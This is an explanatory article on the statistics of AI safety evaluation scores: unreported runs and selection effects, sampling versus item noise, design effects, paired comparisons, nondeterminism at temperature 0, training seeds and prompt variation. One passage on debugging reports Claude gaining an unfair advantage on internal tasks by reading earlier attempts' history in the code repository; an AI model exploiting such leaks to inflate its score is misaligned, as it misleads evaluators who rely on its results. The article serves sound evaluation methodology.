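# Statistical inference from all AI evaluation attempts, not only the reported run

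## What does a reported evaluation score leave out?

An AI safety evaluation tests how an AI system behaves or what it can do. Evaluators give the system a set of questions or tasks, score each response, and usually publish the outcome as a single percentage. Developers use these percentages to decide whether to release a model, and governments and outside researchers use them to check on the developers. The published percentage is rarely the only one the evaluators obtained. They may have run the test a dozen times, on several versions of the model, changing the prompts and scoring rules along the way. Knowing about these other attempts may change what a reader can conclude from the published percentage.

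### Items, attempts, runs and configurations

An *item* is one question, task or scenario, the smallest unit of an evaluation. An item might ask a model to tidy a company's files and instruct it not to touch a folder of medical records that it can access. An *attempt* is one response, or one whole episode of work, by a model on one item. If the model tidies the files and leaves the records alone, the scorer marks that attempt safe. A *run* is one pass through all the items. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls an item a "task" and an attempt a "trial".

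Two attempts by the same model on the same item can end differently because language models choose their words partly at random. The *sampling seed* is the number that determines those random choices, whereas a training seed affects the model itself. The model opens the medical records with one sampling seed but not with another. Results can still vary when the sampling seed is fixed. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* also lists hardware that computes slightly differently each time, randomness in the test environment, and the evaluation procedure itself as sources of variation.

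Anthropic's guide mentions a model that succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another. Suppose we apply those rates to an evaluation of 500 tasks, so that a model behaves safely with probability 0.9 on 250 of them and 0.5 on the other 250. Its true safe rate is the average, 70%. The people running the evaluation don't see these probabilities, only 500 marks of "safe" or "unsafe". Three runs might give 350, 361 and 342 safe marks, or 70.0%, 72.2% and 68.4%, even though the model has not changed.

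The *configuration* is everything the evaluators fix before a run: the model version, the prompt template, the tools, the sampling settings, the scoring method, and the *scaffold* or harness, meaning the software that lets a model act over many steps. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) adds the stopping rule and the resource budget, and argues that a score describes the whole configuration. A claim about the model alone needs more evidence, such as results for several models in several scaffolds. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) likewise states that a benchmark result "is not an intrinsic property of a model".

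A model's score can depend heavily on the harness, the software used to run it on a test, as a case from September 2026 shows. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI agent can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which built the test, reports that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% at best with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The model scored 99.9% with a harness that preserves its reasoning between requests. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% figure. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that many outlets then compared this figure with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored with the standard harness. Both figures are accurate, but the software changed between them as well as the model, so comparing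 7.8% with 62.7% comes much closer to comparing the models.

### What the number is an estimate of

In statistics, the *estimand* is the exact quantity that a score is meant to estimate, and the same percentage can be used to estimate several. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the test's fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider set of similar questions. In the worked example, the safe rate on the 500 tasks is 70%, but the rate across all tasks of that kind could be lower if those 500 happened to be easy.

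Other estimands concern repeated use. AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from an international network of government AI institutes, distinguishes performance in a single trial from performance when users ask the same thing in hundreds of different ways. If a model responds safely to a task nine times in ten, the chance of an unsafe response is 10% in one trial, but the chance of at least one in ten independent trials is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

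The *standard error* measures how far an estimate typically lands from its estimand through chance alone. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions as a random draw from a large unseen pool. For questions with a yes-or-no score, the standard error is then √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the observed score and n the number of questions. If 350 of 500 attempts are safe, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2 percentage points. A 95% *confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, so here it runs from 66% to 74%. The 95% is a property of the procedure, meaning that if many teams each drew their own 500 tasks and computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

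The AAIMES Network gives its own example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with an interval of 74% to 89%. Miller's formula would give 76% to 90%. The network's figures match the Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small samples and for scores near 0% or 100%. Under either formula, a rival model with 87 correct answers may be no better. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such calculations, states that when a model is tested twice, its two scores can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

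All of these intervals account for luck within a run, but they are valid only if nobody chose the run for its score. In the worked example, about one run in sixty scores 74% or higher by chance. The interval around 74% is 70.2% to 77.8%, which just misses the true rate of 70%. This is ordinary bad luck that a 95% interval allows for if the team ran the evaluation once, but if the team ran it sixty times and published the top score, a result like this was more likely than not. A *selection effect* is the bias that arises when someone reports a result because of its value, and the usual formula for the interval has no term for it.

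### Where one result comes out of many

The *complete record* of an evaluation is a log of every attempt anyone made, including failed, aborted, discarded and unreported ones. The *reported run* is the run, or selection of runs, whose score is made public. At least six choices separate the two.

A reported score often leaves out the other versions of the model that were tested. Chatbot Arena is a public site that ranks chatbots by people's votes, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how a company could submit many private variants of a model there and publish only the one that scored best. In the paper's simulations, a weaker family of models can overtake a stronger one this way. The variants may truly differ, and the winner may be the best of them, but its score is still too high on average because good luck helps a variant win.

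Every sampling seed gives an estimate of the same quantity, so a team that reports only its best seed improves its score by luck alone. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) calls the equivalent practice in conventional machine learning "pure noise exploitation". With prompts, one wording may really make a model safer than another, but if a team picks the best of ten wordings on the same 500 tasks, its score will be partly due to luck.

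A reported score can also leave out the results of other scoring methods. Using AgentRewardBench, a collection of agent attempts labeled by human experts, Huang shows that Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first under the experts' labels, but GPT-4o ranks first under labels from an automatic judge, GPT-4o-mini. Anyone who sees both rankings before choosing a scorer can choose which model wins.

Teams also drop tasks they consider broken or ambiguous, often with good reason. Suppose the team in the worked example drops 50 of the tasks on which the model is safe only half the time. The true safe rate on the remaining 450 is 72.2%, even though the model has not changed. More runs would not reveal the shift, because the estimand is now the safe rate on those 450 tasks rather than the original 500.

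The last choice is when to stop rerunning the test. If the scores scatter around 70%, a team that needs 72% and keeps rerunning the test will get it sooner or later, and then has no reason to run it again.

### Cherry-picking and ordinary debugging

Most of these choices also occur in honest work, so it is hard to say where misconduct starts. One catalogue lists 44 questionable research practices in machine learning. Most fall under contamination (test material leaks into training), cherry-picking (researchers choose among runs and settings to make their system look good) or misreporting, and a further group makes results hard for outsiders to reproduce or audit. Ten of the practices are forms of cherry-picking, and the catalogue treats five of those as things a researcher could plausibly do by accident. These include choosing the best prompt after seeing the results, but not choosing the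 best harness afterwards or cutting down the benchmark until one's own system wins. The catalogue gives examples without estimating how common any of the practices are, so it is not evidence that most scores are spurious.

Scores can also change because of legitimate repairs. According to Anthropic's guide, the company's model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. After the fixes, and with a less constrained scaffold, the score was 95%. The 42% was plainly the wrong number to publish, but the 95% combines two kinds of change. Correcting a faulty grader brings the score closer to what the test was meant to measure. The looser scaffold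 is a new configuration, so an older model's score from the tighter one is no longer a fair comparison.

People look for bugs when a score disappoints them, but bugs can also raise scores. For example, Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the history that earlier attempts had left in the code repository. A team that investigates only its bad results will fix the bugs that lower its scores and keep the ones that raise them, so its scores will drift upward even if every fix is correct.

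The team should be able to justify a change without mentioning the score. Fixing a grader that rejected a correct answer meets this test, but choosing a prompt because it "worked better" does not, at least when the result is supposed to describe typical behaviour. A fresh run after the last change, with the configuration frozen, removes the effect of luck in the earlier seeds. The team also needs new test items to remove the effect of any tuning to the old ones.

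The catalogue's compilers doubt that readers could make their own allowances for everything researchers did, even if all of it were reported, because supplementary material can already run to hundreds of pages. Someone would still have to draw a valid conclusion from the complete record.

### The direction of the bias depends on the claim

Evaluation scores increasingly serve as evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a developer might argue that an assistant is safe to give access to company files because it respects limits on its authority, and cite a test of that behaviour. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to the British nuclear industry in 1965. They complain that safety cases for advanced AI rely too heavily on testing a finished model, and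 so treat the system as safe because its developer could not find a problem. If they are right, the strength of such a safety case depends heavily on how hard the developer looked for problems and which results it kept.

For a claim of good behaviour, the concern is that unfavourable results were left out. OpenAI's announcement reported that GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. Discarding a run or prompt that produced failures could only have helped to bring the rate down to 0%. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this, but the percentage alone is not enough to rule it out. A week after launch, the company added a caution to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

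When evaluators claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, the main concern is that its score is too low, which can happen without discarding any results if testers stop trying too early. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites the evaluation group Apollo Research, which observed that models that fail without tools or scaffolding often succeed once testers use better methods to draw out their abilities. If ARC-AGI-3 had tested a dangerous skill, 62.7% would have been the reassuring score. According to the catalogue, optimising an evaluation procedure is essentially never acceptable. That is sound advice for comparing products, but evaluators testing for dangerous capabilities should optimise the prompts and tools because an attacker would.

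Some developers accept in principle that a test can miss some of what a model can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives half marks to one company's promise to use prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools to "avoid underestimating model capabilities", because the company never tied this effort to what real attackers would do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) said that tests at the time were not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

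The same gap in a record can therefore matter little for one claim and a lot for another. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a December report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes attacks by OpenAI models against a simulated company network. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) adds that GPT-6 Astra finished only 11 of its 12 runs because an infrastructure fault stopped the last one. Even if that run is counted as a failure, the model succeeded in 11 of 12 runs (92%), which still supports the conclusion that it can break into such a network. If the fault had stopped one of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs instead, the lost run might have been that model's only success.

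## How much does a score change when the same evaluation is repeated?

The scores of the three runs in the worked example (70.0%, 72.2% and 68.4%) differed only because of the model's random choices. A different draw of 500 tasks would also have changed the score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first source of variation prediction noise and the second data noise. Plainer names are sampling noise and item noise. Extra attempts reduce sampling noise, but only extra tasks reduce item noise, so a team that wants a more precise score needs to know which is larger.

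### Splitting the variance in two

Let p be the probability that the model behaves safely on a task. Suppose the 500 tasks are a random sample from a large pool in which half the tasks have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.5. The team makes K attempts on each of the 500 tasks. The *variance* of the score is the square of its standard error.

Tasks differ in p, and this contributes Var(p), the variance of p across the pool. On a task with a given p, each attempt is like the toss of a biased coin. One toss has variance p(1 − p), and the average of K independent tosses has variance p(1 − p)/K. By the law of total variance, a task's average mark therefore has variance Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/K, where E means the average over the pool. Averaging over n independently drawn tasks divides this by n:

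Variance of the score = Var(p)/n + E[p(1 − p)]/(nK)

The average p is 0.7 and every task lies 0.2 away from it, so Var(p) = 0.2² = 0.04. The coin-toss variance is 0.09 on the easier tasks and 0.25 on the harder ones, or 0.17 on average. With one attempt per task, the standard error is √((0.04 + 0.17)/500), or 2.05 percentage points, which matches the simple formula from the previous section. With ten attempts per task, it falls to √((0.04 + 0.017)/500), or 1.07 points.

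Rerunning the same 500 tasks cannot reduce the standard error below √(0.04/500), or 0.89 points. Even a team that knew every task's p exactly would still have only one draw of 500 tasks. Such a draw typically contains about 11 more or fewer of the easier tasks than the expected 250, which alone moves the score by about 0.89 points.

When a team reruns the same 500 tasks, the first term drops out and only sampling noise changes the score. Single runs scatter around 70% with a standard deviation of √(0.17/500), or 1.84 percentage points. This figure is correct for benchmark accuracy, which is all that matters in Wang's example of a driving test whose questions are public. It is too small for generalized accuracy, which is what most safety claims are about.

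The scores of a few runs also give a poor estimate of the noise. The three runs in the worked example have a standard deviation of 1.9 points, which is very close to the true 1.84 only by luck. With three values, a 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from about half the observed figure to six times it. The marks for each item contain much more information, which is lost if a log keeps only the final score of each run. In a simulation with 100 questions and five attempts at each, Wang found that an estimate of the noise from the five total scores had about 500 times the variance of an estimate from the individual marks.

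To estimate the item noise, the team has to correct for the chance variation that remains in each task's average mark. After three runs, the averages of the 500 tasks have a variance of about 0.04 + 0.17/3 = 0.097, more than twice the true Var(p) of 0.04. The team can estimate the extra 0.17/3 from the disagreement between attempts on the same task, then subtract it. When Wang compared pairs of models on MATH500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, leaving out this correction with five attempts per question produced errors of about 70%, and adding more questions didn't reduce them.

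### Why 5,000 attempts are not 5,000 observations

Ten runs of the worked example produce 5,000 marks, ten for each task. Marks for the same task resemble each other. For example, a task that the model handles safely nine times in ten will mostly produce safe marks however often the team repeats it. The marks are therefore not independent, so the simple formula does not apply with n = 5,000. It would give a standard error of √(0.21/5,000), or 0.65 points.

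Let σ² be the variance of a single mark, here 0.21, and let ρ be the correlation between two marks on the same task. The sum of K marks on one task has variance Kσ² from the marks themselves, plus K(K − 1)ρσ² from the pairs of marks that vary together. Dividing by K² gives the variance of their average:

(σ²/K) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

Independent marks would give a variance of σ²/K. The factor in brackets, called the *design effect*, is how much correlation inflates that variance. Survey statisticians have used it for decades, and *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), a paper on language models that label text, takes it from Kish (1965).

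Two attempts on the same task are independent given p, so their covariance is Var(p) and their correlation ρ is 0.04/0.21, or 0.19. With ten attempts per task, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.19, or 2.71. Multiplying the naive standard error of 0.65 points by √2.71 gives 1.07 points, the same answer as before. For a claim about the whole pool, the 5,000 attempts give the same precision as about 1,840 attempts, each on a different task.

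All the figures below are in percentage points.

| Attempts per task | Standard error for the pool of tasks | Standard deviation on the same 500 tasks | Result of treating all attempts as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.05 | 1.84 | 2.05 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 1.30 | 1.45 |
| 5 | 1.22 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

The last column is always too large for the fixed tasks. With more than one attempt per task, it is too small for the pool, and at 100 attempts per task it is less than a quarter of the correct value.

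Treating repeated runs as independent causes the largest error when the model gives nearly the same answer every time. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, runs each of its 225 short scenarios 30 times per model, for 6,750 runs, at a setting that leaves the model almost no randomness. The correlation between runs of the same scenario is then close to 1, and the design effect is close to 30. Counting the runs as 6,750 independent observations would understate the standard error by a factor of about √30, or 5.5. The paper instead analyses one proportion per scenario. Miller recommends the same procedure in general, averaging the K marks on each item and then computing the standard error across the n averages.

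Items can be correlated with each other too. A safety test might contain one dangerous request reworded twenty times, or ten scenarios set in the same fictional company. Miller's *clustered standard error* allows for this. It starts from the ordinary squared standard error and adds a term for every pair of items in the same cluster:

SE² (clustered) = SE² (ordinary) + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

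Here s̄ is the overall score, and the sum covers all ordered pairs of different items i and j in the same cluster. If items in a cluster tend to succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If they always do, each cluster counts as a single observation. Miller computed clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one was 0.44, a ratio of about three. The ratio was 1.9 on MGSM, which translates the same mathematics problems into many languages, and only 1.1 on RACE-H, another reading test. Tripling the standard error multiplies the variance by nine, so DROP's thousands of questions give about as much precision as a ninth as many independent questions.

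### What repeated running can buy

In the worked example, ten attempts per task nearly halve the standard error. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller benefit from repetition in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*. They tested 16 models on 99 recent programming puzzles from the site LeetCode, running each puzzle five times with each of two prompts, and the site's own judge marked all 15,840 attempts.

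For the median model, the correlation between attempts on the same puzzle was 0.74. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the puzzles, so reruns mostly gave the same results. Repetition can reduce the variance by a factor of at most 1 + E[p(1 − p)]/Var(p), which was 1.34 for the median model. Unlimited reruns would narrow that model's confidence interval by only 14%, and no model's interval could shrink by more than 23%. In the worked example, the factor is 5.25 and the interval could shrink by 56%.

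Zhou and colleagues also pooled all the attempts as if they were independent. The resulting interval was about half the correct width for a claim about new puzzles, and about twice the correct width for a claim about these 99. With correct intervals, the data could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in the ranking.

Zhou and colleagues show that if each new item costs as much as c attempts, a fixed budget gives the most precise estimate with about √(c × E[p(1 − p)]/Var(p)) attempts per item. If a new item costs as much as 25 attempts, the best number is about ten for the worked example but only three for the puzzles. Realistic agent tasks are expensive to write and check, so c may well be larger than 25 for them.

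Running an evaluation at least twice also helps show whether a model's failures are concentrated in particular tasks. If a model scores 70% in a single run of 500 tasks, it could be safe 70% of the time on every task, or always safe on 350 tasks and never safe on the other 150. The standard error for new tasks is the same in both cases, even though the models behave very differently. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three runs to distinguish these cases, then using the rest of the budget for new tasks.

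These numbers come from one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3, where a model's answers vary less than at the usual settings. The paper states this limit. The formulas also apply to safety tests, but the 14% figure may not.

### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose the team in the worked example updates its model and wants to know whether the new version is safer. If each version makes one attempt per task and the team treats the two scores as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is √(2.05² + 2.05²), or 2.90 points. This ignores the fact that both versions faced the same tasks. Miller's *paired standard error* uses it. The team subtracts one version's mark from the other's on each task, and computes the standard error of those 500 differences. The variance of a difference is

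Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

so the more the two versions agree about which tasks are hard, the more the item noise cancels.

If the two versions have nearly the same p as each other on every task, the variation in p between tasks cancels almost completely. The paired standard error is then √(2 × 0.17/500), or 2.61 points, a modest gain. The remaining error is sampling noise, which repetition can reduce. With ten attempts per task, the paired standard error drops to 0.82 points, against 1.51 without pairing, and the smallest difference the team could expect to detect 80% of the time falls from 7.3 points to 2.3. Miller gives a less ideal example, in which two models' scores on each question have a correlation of 0.5 and there is no sampling noise. Detecting a difference of 3 points then takes about 970 questions.

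Wang measured the size of these components in practice, using millions of individual marks and more than 100,000 pairs of models. For paired comparisons, sampling noise was usually larger than item noise, so averaging over repeated attempts could make a comparison much more precise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models scoring near 50% must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant with one attempt per problem and no pairing. Either pairing or averaging alone lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

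This seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues, who found that the choice of items contributed most of the noise. Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates serve different purposes. The uncertainty of a single model's score includes all the item noise, whereas a paired comparison removes the part that the two models share. Temperature also matters, since Wang found that on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, item noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and sampling noise at 0.8, while the total hardly changed. So a developer should mostly add new items to measure how often its model misbehaves, but can gain a lot from reruns when checking whether an update made things worse.

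Wang's rule of thumb is that, with one attempt per item, the paired standard error of a difference is roughly the ordinary standard error of one model's score. The rule gives 2.05 points for the worked example, whose paired standard error is 2.61. The example is noisier because none of its tasks is close to certain success or failure. Wang's model of a typical benchmark has more tasks that are close to certain, and it implies a within-item correlation of 0.5. The correlation is 0.19 in the worked example, and Zhou and colleagues measured 0.74. With ten attempts per item, the design effect is 2.7 for a correlation of 0.19, 5.5 for 0.5 and 7.7 for 0.74. All of Wang's data come from tests with correct answers, though, and nobody has shown that safety tests follow the same pattern.

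### How far agent scores and refusals move

Agents can vary more than models that answer a question in one go, because an early choice changes what the agent sees afterwards. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three open-weight models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They repeated each of the 12 configurations ten times, for a total of 60,000 episodes.

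Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. DeepSWE-preview, for example, averaged 31.4% with one scaffold, but individual runs scored between 28.8% and 32.4%. The standard deviation is more useful than the range, which depends on the number of runs, and it was between 0.7 and 1.8 points. For 500 tasks with independent attempts, the standard deviation can be at most √(0.25/500), or 2.24 points, which would require the model to have a 50% chance of solving every task. The worked example's standard deviation of 1.84 points is therefore at the high end of what occurs in practice.

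Papers often report improvements of 2 or 3 points from one run of each system. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These numbers account only for sampling noise. Nine runs can establish that one agent beats another on these 500 problems, but its advantage on other software problems is also subject to item noise.

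The repeated runs diverged early. Two runs of DeepSWE-preview at its usual temperature typically differed by the fifth *token* (a word or piece of a word). Two runs of Qwen3-32B on the same problem were identical for 93 tokens, after which one run's plan was to search for a particular piece of code and the other's was to check the source code more generally. The first run looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

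The closest equivalent for safety is a study of refusals, *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026), which sent 876 harmful requests to each of four models 20 times, using five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. A separate model labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label varied between attempts for 18% to 28% of the requests.

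That figure mixes the effect of the seed with the effect of temperature. When Larsen held temperature fixed and changed only the seed, 5% to 12% of requests changed label at temperature 0, and 13% to 24% at temperature 1. Many label changes were only between partial compliance and refusal. Averaged over the models, 24.9% of requests changed label across all 20 attempts, but only 11.4% did when partial compliance counted as refusal. A few changes came from the judge. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses at temperature 0 to each of 154 requests, but the judge gave mixed labels to the responses for nine of those requests.

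A flip rate is not a standard error, and it grows with the number of attempts. In the worked example, about two thirds of the tasks would be marked both safe and unsafe within five runs, yet the total score would move by less than 2 points from run to run because most of the flips cancel. Larsen's figures are therefore a serious problem for anyone who wants to know how a model treats a particular request, but a much smaller one for anyone who wants the average over 876 requests. Because at least three quarters of the requests kept the same label across all five seeds at a fixed temperature, refusal tests may resemble Zhou and colleagues' puzzles more than the worked example, and repetition may add little precision to the overall rate.

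Larsen recommends at least three attempts per request, because the majority label among three agrees with the majority among all 20 about 95% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B. For a safety test, however, the rate of compliance matters more than the majority label. A model that complies with a dangerous request in five of 20 attempts has a majority label of "refuse". Three attempts give little information about the compliance rate for any single request. All four models tested were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and Larsen leaves open whether larger models' responses vary as much.

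### Why temperature 0 does not settle the matter

*Temperature* controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. In Larsen's data, responses to the same request differed between runs even at temperature 0, where the model always takes the token it rates most probable (greedy decoding) and the sampling seed should make no difference. Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the same response with all five seeds for 73% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 18%.

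Rounding explains part of this variation. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). A graphics processor splits long sums into pieces, and the order in which it adds them can depend on the *batch*, the group of requests it handles together. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), researchers at Thinking Machines Lab argue that this dependence on the batch is the main cause, because batch size varies with the number of requests reaching the server. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the computation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but the same request may land in a different batch next time. Fixing the sampling seed does not prevent this.

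*Mixture-of-experts* models send each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks. *DiFR* (2025) notes that the choice can depend on which other requests are in the batch, so one user's requests can affect another's output. Some software makes the result independent of the batch, which keeps outputs identical as long as the model, software and hardware stay the same. An evaluator using a company's public service usually can't control any of the three.

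Tiny rounding differences can change a model's answer when two tokens are nearly tied. In one example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another, and the two answers then diverged. The team tested four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With the common 16-bit number format BF16, the accuracy of one small reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 points on AIME'24, which has only 30 problems worth 3.3 points each, and 1.04 points on the 500 problems of MATH500. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation fell to zero on AIME'24 and 0.12 points on MATH500. Because the team deliberately changed the hardware, these figures describe variation between laboratories better than variation between two runs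 on one machine.

Bjarnason and colleagues repeated runs in one setup and found that standard deviations were no smaller at temperature 0 than at the usual temperatures. They note that some were larger, but the biggest increase, from 0.7 to 1.2 points, could be due to chance with ten runs at each setting. Their data are therefore better evidence that the noise persists at temperature 0 than that it grows.

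Making an evaluation perfectly repeatable may not improve it. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because it changes the behaviour under test. Suppose that each task in the worked example depends on a single decision, whether to open the medical records. At temperature 0 the model always takes the likelier option, so it behaves safely on all 250 tasks with p = 0.9. Suppose the 250 evenly balanced tasks fall half one way and half the other. The score rises to 75%, but the evaluation no longer records the one-in-ten failures that users at normal settings will still encounter. The item variance grows from 0.04 to 0.19, which puts the standard error at 1.94 points, and repeating the evaluation will not reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also reduce a real agent's score. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of its problems at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at temperature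 0, with the same scaffold.

### Training seeds

Everything so far concerns one finished model. Retraining it with the same data and method but a different training seed produces a different model, which adds another source of variation in the score. A sampling seed affects each item separately, so its effects tend to cancel out across 500 items, but a training seed can make the model better or worse on many items at once. Wang points out that the usual formulas for sampling noise fail here because they assume that chance affects each item independently.

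In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) taught models to reason in Greek. After weeks of comparing training data and methods, they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, which set the starting values of the added weights and the order of the data. The three models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The 7.7-point gap was larger than every effect of data or method they had measured, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

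Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the error from the choice of 1,000 test items at ±3.4 points, and describe the variation from training as roughly twice as large. This comparison is loose because it compares a range with a margin of error. If ±3.4 is the usual 95% margin, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and the standard deviation across the three training seeds, 4.4 points, is two and a half times that. But three seeds are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. The 95% interval they give is 2.3 to 27.7 points, which would make training noise anything from slightly larger than the item noise to sixteen times as large. The lowest-scoring model also failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of items, against 10% and 3% for the other two, so its score looks more like the result of an occasional breakdown in training than ordinary scatter. The effect of the training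 seed also depends on the benchmark. Wang found that training seeds produced more significant differences than chance would predict on one benchmark, and fewer on another.

A developer that tests the exact model it will release can ignore variation between training seeds, because users will get only that model. The variation does matter for a claim that a training method makes models safer, or that last month's test results still hold for a retrained version. If training seeds had a standard deviation of 4.4 points in the worked example, the standard error for a claim about the method, based on one model and one run, would be √(4.4² + 2.05²), or 4.9 points. Ten runs of that model would reduce it only to 4.5, and reducing it much further would require training more models. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that detecting even their largest effect, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 training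 seeds for each method, more than they had the resources to train.

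## How much does a score change with the prompt, format or scaffold?

Suppose the team in the worked example writes one prompt template, meaning the standing instructions that surround each task, and runs its 500 tasks a hundred times. The average score will almost certainly land within half a point of that template's true safe rate on those tasks. If a different wording would have raised the safe rate from 70% to 74%, the hundred runs would not show it, because they all used the same wording. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to grade language learners, points out that a prompt's effect is the same in every run, so agreement between runs supports conclusions only about that prompt and that model.

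### Is the prompt fixed or a random draw?

A company that will ship its assistant with one template needs to know the safe rate under that template. The template is then *fixed*, and the standard errors from the previous section apply. If customers will write their own instructions, it makes more sense to treat the tested template as a *random* draw from a population of plausible wordings. The estimand is then the average safe rate over that population, and a team that tested one template has sampled only one wording from it.

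Suppose the safe rates of plausible templates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points around 70%, and that each template shifts every task by about the same amount. With V templates, n tasks, and K attempts at each task under each template,

Variance of the score = 0.03²/V + 0.04/n + 0.17/(nVK)

The second and third terms are the item noise and sampling noise described earlier. Only extra templates reduce the first term. The standard errors below are in percentage points.

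| Design | Total attempts | One fixed template | Population of templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 template, 500 tasks, 1 attempt each | 500 | 2.05 | 3.63 |
| 1 template, 500 tasks, 10 attempts each | 5,000 | 1.07 | 3.18 |
| 1 template, 5,000 tasks, 1 attempt each | 5,000 | 0.65 | 3.07 |
| 10 templates, 500 tasks, 1 attempt each | 5,000 | 2.05 for each template | 1.43 |

The usual confidence interval ignores the first term, so it contains the population average less often as the number of tasks grows. With one template and 500 tasks, a nominal 95% interval contains the average about 73% of the time. With 5,000 tasks, the interval is a third as wide and contains the average 32% of the time. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found the same decline in simulations and in data from Chatbot Arena.

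The 3 points in this example are an assumption. A record with a single template can't show how much templates differ, and a record with two or three gives only a rough idea.

Evaluators also have to decide which wordings belong to the population. Messing requires that they all measure the same thing, so the task, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method must stay constant. The population can therefore include reworded instructions, but not a switch from multiple-choice to open-ended answers. Evaluators also have to decide whether to treat models as random or fixed. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* recommends treating them as random when the conclusion is about capable models in general, whereas Messing treats them as fixed because evaluators choose them deliberately. Most safety claims are about a named model, so the model is fixed.

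### The distribution of scores across prompts

The practice of reporting scores from more than one prompt grew out of a few papers from around 2024. Sclar and colleagues had shown that small formatting changes could move an open model's accuracy on some tasks by up to 76 points. Mizrahi and colleagues proposed averaging over many templates, but an average can hide a few on which the model behaves badly. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, estimated the whole distribution of scores.

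A template's score is its average over all the items. The 5% *quantile* is the score that only one template in twenty falls below. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest reading it as what a user with no skill at prompting might get, the 50% quantile as typical performance, and the 95% quantile as what an expert could achieve. If the template scores in the worked example follow a bell curve, these quantiles are about 65%, 70% and 75%. Testing more templates gives a better estimate of the 5% quantile but does not shrink the gap between it and the 50% quantile, because the spread is a property of the model and the templates.

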